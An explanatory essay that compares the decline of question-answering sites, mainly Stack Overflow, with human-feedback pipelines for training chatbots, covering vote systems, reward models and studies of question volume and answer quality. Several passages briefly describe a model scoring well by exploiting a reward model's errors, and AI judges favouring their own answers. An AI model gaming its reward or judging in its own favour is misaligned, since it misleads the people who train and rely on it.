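# What the decline of community question-answering sites teaches about human feedback pipelines

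## How question-answering sites and model training collect human judgements

A question-answering site is a website where members of the public ask and answer questions and vote on the answers. Yahoo Answers opened to the public in December 2005, the programming site Stack Overflow in 2008 and Quora in 2010. Stack Overflow later became the flagship of Stack Exchange, a network of sites that share the same rules but cover different subjects. Volunteers did nearly all the work on these sites and received points, badges and rank in return. Yahoo closed its site in May 2021. Stack Overflow is still open, but it now receives less than 1% of the monthly questions it did at its peak in 2014.

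Companies that build AI chatbots also collect human judgements of answers. Once a language model has learned to predict text, they use these judgements of its answers to change how it responds. This process is called the feedback pipeline. Some judgements come from paid raters, who compare or score answers, and others come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply.

Researchers have studied question-answering sites for two decades, using public votes and rule changes with known dates. AI companies publish far less about their raters. Findings from the sites can therefore help identify where a feedback pipeline might go wrong, but each one needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to raters or chatbot users.

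### Votes, points and privileges on the sites

On a Stack Exchange site, a member posts a question and tags it by subject. Other members post answers, readers vote each answer up or down, and answers with more votes normally appear higher on the page. The asker may also mark one answer as accepted. Votes and acceptance come from people who know different things. The asker has usually tried the advice on the problem they posted. The voters, many of whom arrive later from a search engine, may have tried it on a problem of their own or may only have read it.

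Votes also feed reputation, the public point total beside each member's name. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018), Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky wrote that the first version did little more than give the writer ten points for each upvote on an answer. A downvote took two points from the writer and, to deter abuse, one from the voter. Reddit's "karma" score inspired the system, and Spolsky was surprised that a number after people's names rewarded them at all. He explained that people like to know they have made a difference. He also thought such rewards were "a very weak force". People don't learn French to earn points in a language app, but someone already learning may open the app every day to protect a streak.

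Reputation also unlocks privileges. Members historically needed 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, though Stack Overflow has begun giving newer members "free votes" before they reach those totals (Stack Overflow, 2025). Higher totals let members edit other people's posts without review or vote to close a question. Members may therefore want points both for the reputation itself and for the privileges, and Jiang (2025) built an economic model around these social and instrumental motives.

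A badge is a public award for reaching a set target. Some targets depend on other people. For example, a member earns the gold "Famous Question" badge when a question they asked reaches 10,000 views. Other targets count a member's own actions, such as votes cast, so members can reach them without anyone else's approval.

Members elect volunteer moderators, who handle posts that members have flagged, delete the worst of them and suspend accounts. A candidate needs at least 300 reputation points on most of the sites and 3,000 on Stack Overflow.

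Yahoo Answers also used points, but for different things. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) lists its point values. The source for Stack Overflow's accepted-answer bonus is *learning from stackoverflow point system*, a thread on a forum for people who run similar sites.

| Action | Yahoo Answers (Liu and Miao) | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
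| Logging in, each day | +1 | 0 |
| Posting an answer | +5 | 0 |
| Having an answer chosen as best, or accepted | +10 | +15 |
| Receiving an upvote on an answer | not listed | +10 |
| Receiving a downvote on an answer | not listed | −2 |
| Voting down someone else's answer | not listed | −1 |
| Asking a question | −5 | 0 |
| Choosing the best answer to one's own question | +3 | +2 |

Yahoo awarded points for an answer before anyone had judged it, and this timing matters more than the exact number of points. On Stack Overflow, an answer earns no reputation unless someone votes for it or accepts it. Yahoo members advanced through seven levels by collecting points. The early levels raised their daily limits, from 20 answers at the first level to 160 at the fourth, so members could earn the right to post more by posting a lot.

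On Yahoo Answers, the asker chose the best answer. If the asker didn't choose one, other members voted, until Yahoo abolished that vote in 2014. For most of the site's life, choosing a best answer also closed the question, so a wrong choice remained the best answer. On Stack Exchange, a better answer can be posted years later and rank above the old one.

Quora put more weight on who was answering. Until April 2021 it required members to register under their real names. From 2012 it named about 150 "Top Writers" a year, who received gifts and invitations to events, and from August 2021 contributors could earn some money from their writing. An algorithm ranks the answers, and software does much of the moderating.

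The rules for awarding reputation also changed. In 2010, Stack Overflow halved the reward for an upvoted question to five points, reasoning that answers have more intrinsic value than questions (*Important Reputation Rule Changes*). It restored the reward to ten points in 2019 (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*). Both changes applied to past votes, so reputation totals changed without any new votes, and researchers comparing reputation across those years have to allow for this.

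A more recent change affects what a vote means. Stack Overflow used to close questions that invited opinion, which left mostly questions where a solution either worked or did not. In February 2026 it opened such questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026, March round-up). A preview of the redesigned site (Stack Overflow, 2026) includes personal experience and recommendations alongside the search for a single right answer. A vote for a recommendation is probably closer to agreement than to a report that something worked.

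### From two answers to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives the likely causes and a way to tell them apart, while answer B names a single cause with great confidence. A rater reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

Training may involve far more answers than people could ever read, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This is the reward model. It takes a question and an answer and produces one number, the score r, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

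P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three points gives about 0.95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1.

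During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 (−ln 0.73) if the rater picked A and 1.31 (−ln 0.27) if the rater picked B. Picking B also pushes the two scores nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where they best fit the raters' choices.

The formula has no term for the rater's knowledge, pay or tiredness. Raters' preference for some feature of the answers, such as length, is therefore scored as if it were quality. Position bias is the tendency to choose an answer partly because of its place in the list. If developers shuffle the order, this bias mostly adds noise to the scores without favouring one kind of answer.

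In the last step, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Some pipelines instead use direct preference optimisation, which applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

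### Raters, users and AI judges

Paid raters follow written instructions to judge items that someone else has chosen. A client can test how careful they are by including check questions, whose right answers it already knows. This method is older than chatbots. Liu and Miao describe reCAPTCHA, a test that asked website visitors to type two distorted words from scanned books. The system already had the correct answer for one of the words. If the visitor typed that word correctly, the system accepted their reading of the other.

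User feedback covers thumbs up or down, regenerated answers and return visits. Users are not paid, given instructions or assigned answers to judge. A thumbs up or down also differs from a preference label because it rates one answer instead of comparing two.

AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once did. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. The earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback is constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. People write a list of principles, and a model then picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from the list. Training then proceeds as it would with human labels.

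From late 2024, developers also increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a single prompt. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten items, including that the answer lists exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture. An AI judge checks each answer against the rubric, and training rewards answers that meet more of the criteria.

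Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find AI-written preferences about as good as human ones. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. For instance, AI judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, and collecting more of their labels would not remove this bias. Some pipelines send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert's description of human data as low in bias is open to question, since votes on question-answering sites are also human data and researchers have studied their biases for years.

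### Two comparisons

In the first comparison, the paid rater resembles the site's contributor. Both do small pieces of work for a reward, on terms someone else sets, and both may find ways to get the reward with less care than intended. Liu and Miao grouped the two kinds of worker together in a 2016 survey that covered Yahoo Answers, Stack Overflow and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks.

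Site contributors and the raters who judge model outputs are only partly alike. A contributor chooses which questions to answer, builds a public record and can stop at any time without penalty. A rater works for money, usually out of public view, for a client who can reject the work. Rating is also closer to voting than to answering, but voters earn no points for voting, and on Stack Overflow they lose one for voting against an answer. The closest thing to paid rating on the sites is probably voting or reviewing to earn a badge.

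A site member who notices that quick, confident answers collect upvotes may write more of them. Reinforcement learning has the same effect on a model, even if the model doesn't notice the pattern. The pressure on the model is also stronger, because during this training only the reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model change its behaviour. People have other reasons to answer questions, which is why Spolsky thought points could do only so much. The model's score also comes from a reward model that predicts human judgements, so the model can score well because of the reward model's mistakes as well as people's.

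A finding about question-answering sites may apply to raters but not to the model, or the reverse. If points lead members to answer hastily, that is a reason to check whether raters paid per item also rush, but it has little bearing on the model. If voters favour long answers regardless of quality, the concern is that the model will learn to write long answers.

### Site votes as training data

The two systems are also directly connected, because researchers have trained models on site votes. The two studies below describe methods and models that the field no longer uses, but they show in detail how researchers turned votes into a training signal.

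In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021) built 5.8 million training pairs from the public archive of Stack Exchange posts. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one if the asker had accepted it. An answer with a negative vote total got −1. They then drew two answers with different scores from the same question and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, skipping questions without such a pair.

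The score is logarithmic, so each extra vote matters less as the total grows. An answer with 7 votes scores 3 and one with 31 scores 5. Acceptance adds one point, about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 7 votes ties with an unaccepted one with 15. Once two answers are paired, the size of the gap between their scores is ignored. The method also doesn't adjust for how long an answer had been collecting votes.

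Askell and colleagues used these pairs in the first stage of training their reward models. That stage used a mixture of site data, about 70% of it from Stack Exchange and the rest from Reddit and Wikipedia. The second stage used much smaller datasets for particular tasks. One of those datasets held pairs of summaries ranked by trained human workers, so a single reward model learned first from volunteers' votes and then from workers' labels. When the second stage used only 500 pairs, the first stage clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but had no evident effect on smaller ones. The benefit shrank when the second stage used 5,000 pairs.

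Askell and colleagues got better results when they taught models that the better answer in each pair should be labelled "good" and the worse one "bad" than when they used the original ranking from votes. Average accuracy on later tasks was 5% higher at 500 pairs and 2% higher at 5,000. Their explanation was that each new task has its own ranking, and a model that has learned the old one too firmly must first unlearn it. They tested this on artificial data, a random ranking of 676 letter pairs that they scrambled by varying amounts. The more the first ranking differed from the second, the less training on it helped, and past a certain point it did harm.

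Askell and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on comparisons drawn from votes transferred poorly. It transferred well only when it was also trained to predict the text of the better answer. They suspected that without this extra training the model learned trivial features, such as length, but they did not test this directly.

The second study went further and used votes to train a model to answer questions. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, trained GPT Neo 125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The largest model in the earlier study had 52 billion. They took Stack Overflow questions about Python and dropped any post with code, links or images, which left 6,946 training entries. After training the model to imitate the human answers, they converted votes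 into rewards in two ways. The first method divided an answer's votes by the number of answers to the question and scaled the result. The second used nearly the same logarithmic score as Askell and colleagues and compared answers in pairs.

Votes supplied only 1,804 pairs after filtering, which was not enough, so Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had their own model write 6,872 more answers to serve as poor examples. By those counts, about four in five comparisons were between a person's answer and a machine's. The two reward models were 93% and 95% accurate on held-out data, but much of that accuracy may reflect how easy it is to tell human text from the output of a very small model.

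Reinforcement learning with the pairwise reward model failed, and the language model produced repeated words and incoherent sentences. Training was stable with the scaled votes. Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward from 0.126 after imitation to 0.187, but the overlap in wording with the human answers barely changed. The advantage in reward disappeared when each model wrote ten answers and kept its best (0.371 against 0.375).

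The two reward models' scores also barely agreed on which answers were better, although both models drew on the same votes. The study used too small a model and too many machine-written examples to establish why, but the disagreement shows that the method of converting votes into numbers mattered considerably.

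## Question counts and departures: how the sites declined

Votes on question-answering sites are useful as training data only while people keep posting and voting, and on Stack Overflow people have almost stopped posting. The site received 207,169 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Both counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article in KIberblick, a German publication for IT professionals, lists the results of a query on data up to 24 October 2026.

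| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (highest month) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The site's monthly question count fell by about 98,000 in the 104 months before ChatGPT's release and by about 108,000 in the 46 months after it. The count had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT could have contributed to the decline. After the release, the site lost almost all of its remaining monthly questions, and the count fell more than twice as fast as before.

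### Why the counts differ

The query counts only questions that still exist when someone runs it. Writers and moderators have had more time to delete questions from older months, so the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the 99.5% in the table.

Counts for recent months also change. In early August, PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported 1,442 questions for July 2026. A week later, *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, gave 1,304, and by late October KIberblick found 1,175. Deletion would explain the falling July counts, but not the change for December 2025, when PPC Land gave 3,314 questions and KIberblick's later query found 4,166. Neither outlet explains the increase.

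Small changes between recent months therefore mean little. PPC Land noted that July 2026 was 34% above June, but in KIberblick's later figures July is well below June. Press figures based on part of a month are even less reliable. In January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at about 300 questions, apparently after counting only the first days of January. PPC Land's data show 2,910 for the full month.

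### Yahoo Answers and Quora

Yahoo Answers closed in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the closure. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign that such sites were in trouble for reasons beyond AI. The paper uses Stack Overflow's layoffs of 28% of its staff to make the same point, but those came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

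Quora is still open. According to Huxiu, it has turned from a question-answering site into an AI aggregator, a service that gives people access to AI models from several companies. This suggests that the business has moved away from volunteers' answers, but it doesn't show how many people still write them. Only Stack Overflow's decline is documented well enough to check whether its timing fits the proposed explanations.

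### Explanations for the fall before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), from a newsletter about the software industry, dates the decline from 2014. Moderators became more efficient that year, closing more questions and closing them faster. The newsletter's writer stopped asking questions around then because Stack Overflow felt unwelcoming.

Yearly totals fit this account less well than the monthly peak does. In PPC Land's data, the site received over two million questions every year from 2013 to 2017, peaking in 2016. The last column below extends a straight line through the 2016 and 2019 totals, which falls by about 143,000 questions a year.

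| Year | Questions (thousands) | Straight line from 2016 and 2019 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184 | 2,184 |
| 2018 | 1,876 | 1,899 |
| 2019 | 1,756 | 1,756 |
| 2020 | 1,855 | 1,613 |
| 2022 | 1,336 | 1,328 |
| 2023 | 789 | 1,185 |
| 2024 | 399 | 1,042 |
| 2025 | 109 | 900 |

If strict closing had driven people away at once, the yearly total would have dropped soon after 2014. A slower effect is still possible, because a newcomer whose first question is closed may never become a regular. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. That figure doesn't show whether the treatment of new users got worse in 2014. The count also falls if moderators delete more weak questions, even when just as many people ask. The programming blog wiert.me points to a public query that includes deleted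 questions, which would be a better way to test whether strict closing drove people away.

Another possibility is that members had already answered most of the easy questions, so people found old answers through a search engine and had less to ask. New questions should then have shifted gradually towards rarer subjects. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used software to sort questions about the programming language Python into topics. After ChatGPT's release, the most common fifth of topics lost share and the rarest fifth gained. They found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis on 2019 to 2022. The code in questions had not become more complex either in the year before the release. Both results count against easy questions running out in those years, though neither covers the first part of the decline.

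People may also have gone elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, which developers began joining around 2020. It also notes that questions fell faster from June 2020. But the first pandemic lockdowns had just pushed the count up, and by 2022 the total was back within 1% of the earlier trend, so the faster fall looks mostly like the end of a temporary rise. If chat groups took many askers after 2020, the loss does not show up as a departure from that trend.

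The dates are evidence against any sudden cause in 2014 or 2020. They are consistent with a gradual one, such as the slow discouragement of newcomers, but yearly totals aren't enough to tell one gradual cause from another. The break after 2022 is much clearer. The 2023 total was a third below the line, and the 2025 total was 88% below it. The site received about as many questions in all of 2025 as in November 2022 alone.

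### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

Because the question count was already falling, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) therefore compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Mathematics Stack Exchange and the research-level Math Overflow, since the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although some people there used it through VPNs.

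The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose posts on one site fall to 70% of their old level while posts on comparable sites fall to 90%. The first site has kept 70/90, or about 78%, of what the comparison would predict, so the estimated effect is a fall of 22%. The researchers fitted a version of this to weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2019 to June 2023:

IHS(posts) = α + λ + β × Treated + θ × t + error

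IHS is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves much like a logarithm but works when a site has no posts. The term α accounts for each site's usual size, λ accounts for anything that affected all sites in a given week, and θ lets each site have its own steady trend over time t. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow.

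The estimate of β was −0.17, a fall of 15.6%, with a standard error of 0.061 and a 95% range from about 5% to about 25%. For questions alone, the estimated fall was smaller, at about 11%, and less certain. The effect grew over time and had levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The raw count dropped further, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 within six months, but part of that drop came from the older trend or from changes that the other sites shared.

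The method assumes that activity on the sites would have moved together if ChatGPT had not appeared. If some mathematicians and Russian or Chinese programmers also switched to ChatGPT, activity on the comparison sites fell too, and the estimate is too low. The journal version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), treats its estimate as a lower bound for this reason.

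Early estimates of the decline quickly went out of date. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2023 study and describes the decline since ChatGPT as a modest 2.6%. By the time the 2025 paper appeared, the monthly question count had fallen by more than 90%.

Reddit offers a different comparison, because programmers discuss similar subjects there. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch et al., 2024) found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's developer communities. Pang and colleagues report that, in that study, Stack Overflow lost 12% of daily visits and more than 10% of questions. They attribute Reddit's resilience to stronger social ties. If programmers had lost interest in talking to each other online, Reddit should have declined too. A chatbot can serve people who visit a forum mainly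 for answers, but it is less able to replace the company of other people.

The change may reach beyond question-answering sites. *Coding Alone?* followed developers on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and found a weaker link than before between how much code a developer produced and how much they took part in public exchange there. Stack Overflow's moderators can't have caused this, but the study doesn't prove that AI did.

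### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that the site was losing good posts along with poor ones. They used the votes each post received in its first five weeks to test whether chatbots had taken only the weak questions, which might have left the site smaller but better. Average upvotes and downvotes did not change after ChatGPT's release.

Using a different measure, Han and colleagues found a large change in the difficulty of questions. They had an AI model sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic, 53% intermediate and 15% advanced. Three years later, the shares were about 7%, 35% and 54%.

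Both findings can be true. The vote study ended after six months, and votes don't measure difficulty, since a basic question that thousands of people share may collect more votes than a hard one that matters to ten. Voters may also judge a post against whatever else is on the site, so the average can stay level while the questions change. A steady approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the mix of items has stayed the same, on a site or in a feedback pipeline.

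Advanced questions made up a growing share of the total, but their number probably fell. If the whole site had the same mix as the questions in the study, advanced questions fell by more than 80%, from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Basic ones fell from about 37,000 to fewer than 300 over the same period.

Han and colleagues also argue that easy questions declined almost entirely in subjects where AI models had plenty of training data, which would point strongly to chatbots as the cause. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The weekly change in the share of basic questions became steeper by 0.13 percentage points in the most common subjects and by 0.11 in the rarest, though the latter was not statistically significant. The two estimates are close, and the rare subjects may have had too few questions for a precise estimate.

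Pang and colleagues also cite evidence that casual users' questions became more novel after ChatGPT's release. This may mean that people used a chatbot for the basics and brought more original questions to the site. The same shift would also occur if everyone with an ordinary question stopped asking there.

### Which members left

Researchers disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that newer members were the most likely to leave, but the journal version of the four-site comparison reported that posting fell similarly among more and less experienced members.

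Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland studied 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), which summarises his working paper, members with high reputation left at an accelerating rate after generative AI spread in 2022. Less established members tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed. Ching attributes this to "signal compression". When a chatbot can produce an expert-looking answer in seconds, years of learning no longer make a person's answer stand out, and experts have less reason to write one.

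The result as described is narrower than the article's claim that the people most likely to withdraw are often the most knowledgeable. A group's departure rate can rise and still be lower than everyone else's. The summary also doesn't mention a comparison site or how long a member had to be silent to count as gone. Without a comparison, other causes remain possible. Experts had fewer questions to answer each month, and in mid-2023 many moderators and contributors went on strike over the company's AI policy. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) connects that dispute to older tensions between the community and the company.

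Activity records can't settle this because they show when a member last posted but not why the member left. An expert who felt devalued looks the same in the data as one who changed jobs or ran out of interesting questions. Researchers can use surveys to ask for reasons, but people who have left are hard to reach. The 217 respondents in Pang and colleagues' survey said they used AI for convenience and still turned to communities for complex questions or ones where trust mattered. However, the researchers recruited many of them on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-answering site, where people who had given up on such communities would be hard to find.

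Post counts may not show how much human effort a site receives, because chatbots may have written some of the remaining posts that appear under people's names. In a study by Qiu and Shan, summarised by the University of Florida, members who used AI to write answers posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who did not, although heavy reliance on AI could reduce participation.

### Stack Overflow's reply

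Stack Overflow published a reply on 29 October 2026, a day after the count of fewer than 1,000 monthly questions had spread on a programmers' forum. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the reply at length. The company's head of community argued that the headlines wrongly presented a change in how people reach knowledge as a loss of that knowledge. AI companies use the site's answers to train and improve their models, so a developer may now see a Stack Overflow answer inside a coding tool without visiting the site. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

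The reply is right that question counts don't measure the archive's usefulness. They leave out readers, and the archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But the reply doesn't address the concern about new material. PPC Land counted 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, about one for every 2,000 already in the archive. With so few new questions, the archive will describe current software less and less well as programmers' tools change.

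The company also has a commercial interest in this argument, and it has predicted poorly in the past. In August 2023, Stack Overflow forecast that generative AI would create more developers, who would bring new questions and more users to the site. The site received about a seventh as many questions in 2025 as in 2023.

### Whether raters and users could leave too

The site's decline has already reduced one source of human judgements. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted questions with an accepted answer in periods before and after ChatGPT's release and found that they fell 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. That comparison doesn't account for the earlier trend, but volumes have since dropped much further. Repeating Askell and colleagues' method on recent software would require questions with at least two answers whose vote totals differ, and few new ones now appear.

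Programmers who ask a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow can rate its answers with a thumbs up or down, so the chatbot's owner may gain judgements as the public site loses them. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, this feedback is private, so a company with an early lead could learn from its users while its rivals lose the public data they would have trained on.

Having more users doesn't mean that each one gives more feedback. People may stop giving feedback once most answers are good enough, or give it only when something goes wrong. The remaining feedback would then come from unusual conversations, and the total could still rise because more people were using the product.

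Paid raters have less in common with the experts in Ching's study. Signal compression depends on an audience, and raters have no public reputation for a chatbot to devalue. A company can also raise their pay, which Stack Overflow could not do for its volunteers. The change in questions that Han and colleagues found is a closer parallel. If AI judges handle the easy comparisons and people get the rest, each human label will need more skill. Fewer people would then be qualified for the work, so raters could become scarce even if nobody left.

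None of these studies of Stack Overflow counted raters or feedback clicks, so they give no direct evidence that the supply of either is shrinking. AI companies could use their own records to check how many qualified raters accept a task at a given rate of pay, and how that number changes as tasks get harder. They could also compare feedback clicks per thousand conversations among the same users before and after a new model replaces an old one. Tracking the same users matters because a growing product keeps adding new ones, who may click more or less often.

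## Measurements of answer and rating quality over time

A count of questions or raters measures how much human judgement a system receives, but not how good that judgement is. Quality can change within an afternoon, over a member's years on a site, or over the life of the site. These changes need separate measurements because they can go in opposite directions. For example, a member might write worse answers late in the evening but still improve from year to year.

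### Within one sitting

Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, looked for signs of tiredness in millions of Stack Exchange answers from 2008 to 2014. Nobody had graded the answers, so they used four proxies for quality: whether the asker accepted the answer, and its number of words, lines of code and links. They excluded questions with only one answer, because an asker may accept an answer just because there is no other.

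In this study, a session is a run of answers by one person with no gap longer than 100 minutes. Most gaps were either 10 to 20 minutes or more than 1,000 minutes, so other cut-offs between those ranges gave similar results. About 73% of sessions contained a single answer, and 97% contained five or fewer.

The researchers compared first and last answers only within sessions of the same length. People who write several answers in a sitting have a higher share of them accepted throughout, probably because they are more experienced, so mixing long and short sessions would have hidden the decline within each session. In sessions of four answers, askers accepted about 36% of the first answers and less than 33.5% of the last. Last answers were also about 20% shorter and had roughly 10% fewer lines of code and links.

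As a check, Ferrara and colleagues kept each member's answers in order but shuffled the time gaps between them, which moved the session boundaries to arbitrary places. The decline disappeared, so it depends on an answer's position in a real session rather than on slower trends or differences between members.

The researchers suspect fatigue, boredom or loss of attention, but the order in which members choose questions could also explain the decline. Someone who opens the site may start with the question they know best and work down, so their later answers would be shorter and less successful even if they stayed alert. Paid raters usually judge whatever the client sends them, so a decline with this cause would not carry over to their work.

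Image labelling is a cleaner test, because workers don't choose the images and researchers know the right answers. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that accuracy averaged 94.9% but changed considerably within the session for some workers. One worker was nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. That worker still passed, with eight of the ten checks right, so a handful of check questions can miss a slump. The paper's examples were chosen because they drifted, so they don't show how common such slumps are. Comparing two long answers takes far more reading than labelling a picture, so raters of chatbot answers may tire sooner.

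### Over a member's career

Askers accept answers from longer-standing members more often. Ferrara and colleagues sorted answers by how long the writer had been active and found that askers had accepted 25% of those in the tenth with the newest writers and 40% in the tenth with the most experienced. The decline within a session was about the same for newcomers and veterans.

This doesn't prove that anyone improved. Suppose ten people join a site and answer questions equally often. Askers accept 40% of the answers from five of them and 10% from the other five, so the average is 25%. If the weaker five leave, the average rises to 40% without anyone improving. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers tend to drop out.

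Posnett, Warburg and colleagues, in *Mining Stack Exchange* (2012), avoided this problem by comparing each member's answer scores (upvotes minus downvotes) between the first and second halves of their time on the site. They presented results from Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site for system administrators, because Stack Overflow was too large for their calculations. The two halves looked almost identical, both for the top 5% of members and for everyone else.

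Early scores were a fair guide to later ones. Among members with more than ten answers, those whose first five put them in the top 5% kept scoring above the rest, though by a smaller margin. The bottom 5% improved somewhat but still lagged. Chance would produce some of this movement towards the middle, since a few lucky or unlucky votes can put someone at either extreme after five answers. The researchers also calculated a "stickiness coefficient", which is 0 if members show no tendency to stay above or below the average and 1 if they always stay on the same side. The coefficient was 0.49, with a 95% range of 0.47 to 0.51.

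Members whose scores stayed level may still have improved. Average scores across Server Fault generally fell over the period, so these members were gaining relative to others. Their older answers had also had more time to collect votes, which raises scores for the first half of a career. *Individual focus and knowledge contribution* (2010) similarly compared the first and second halves of people's contributions and found a slight average improvement on Yahoo Answers and on Naver KnowledgeIn, a Korean site, but no significant change on the Chinese site Baidu Knows. Because these gains are so small, most of the veterans' advantage probably comes from better answerers staying longer.

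If the same is true of raters, a short trial would predict much of their later performance, and practice alone would add little. But raters may differ, because judging is a different skill from answering and a client can correct raters after each batch of work. A company could test this by comparing raters' trial results with their accuracy on check questions months later.

### Over a site's life

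*Why Is Stack Overflow Failing?* (Srba and Bielikova, 2016) found that the share of Stack Overflow questions that went unanswered or were deleted rose from about 22% in 2011 to nearly 40% in 2014, according to a summary by the technology news site Motherboard. The number of good questions, judged by upvotes, stayed about the same while the total grew, so their share fell. Members blamed people who asked without searching first, beginners who wanted a solution but no explanation, and "reputation collectors" who answered as many questions as possible for points.

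Both figures include deleted questions, so part of the rise may come from the stricter moderation of 2014. The stable number of good questions is also evidence against a general collapse. Readers who saw questions at random would have noticed a decline, but perhaps not those who saw only the best ones.

Unanswered questions are also easy to miscount. Suppose 80 of 100 questions from last year have an accepted answer, but only 30 of 100 from yesterday do. The site may be no worse, because yesterday's questions have had less time to get one. In *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis*, Ortega, Convertino and colleagues (2014) addressed this with a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The method estimates the chance that a still-open question gets resolved at each moment, and it treats recent questions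 as unfinished instead of failed.

The evidence on Yahoo Answers as a whole is more limited. Ortega and colleagues cite research by Wang and others, who warned that low-value questions add noise as a site grows and reported that Yahoo's traffic fell 23% over four months in 2011. Traffic can fall for many reasons, so the drop is weak evidence about answer quality.

An answer can also get worse without being edited, because the software it describes has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that readers seemed to regard as obsolete. When they checked a sample by hand, about 75% of the answers were obsolete.

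For 58.4% of the obsolete answers, the comment noting that the answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of posting, so the advice was probably out of date from the start. The share is likely lower among obsolete answers in general, because new answers attract the most readers and an older one can become obsolete without anyone noticing. Members updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers, and took an average of 118 days to react when they did. Old upvotes remain in the meantime, so an answer can keep a high score after it stops working.

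### Answers per question as a site grows

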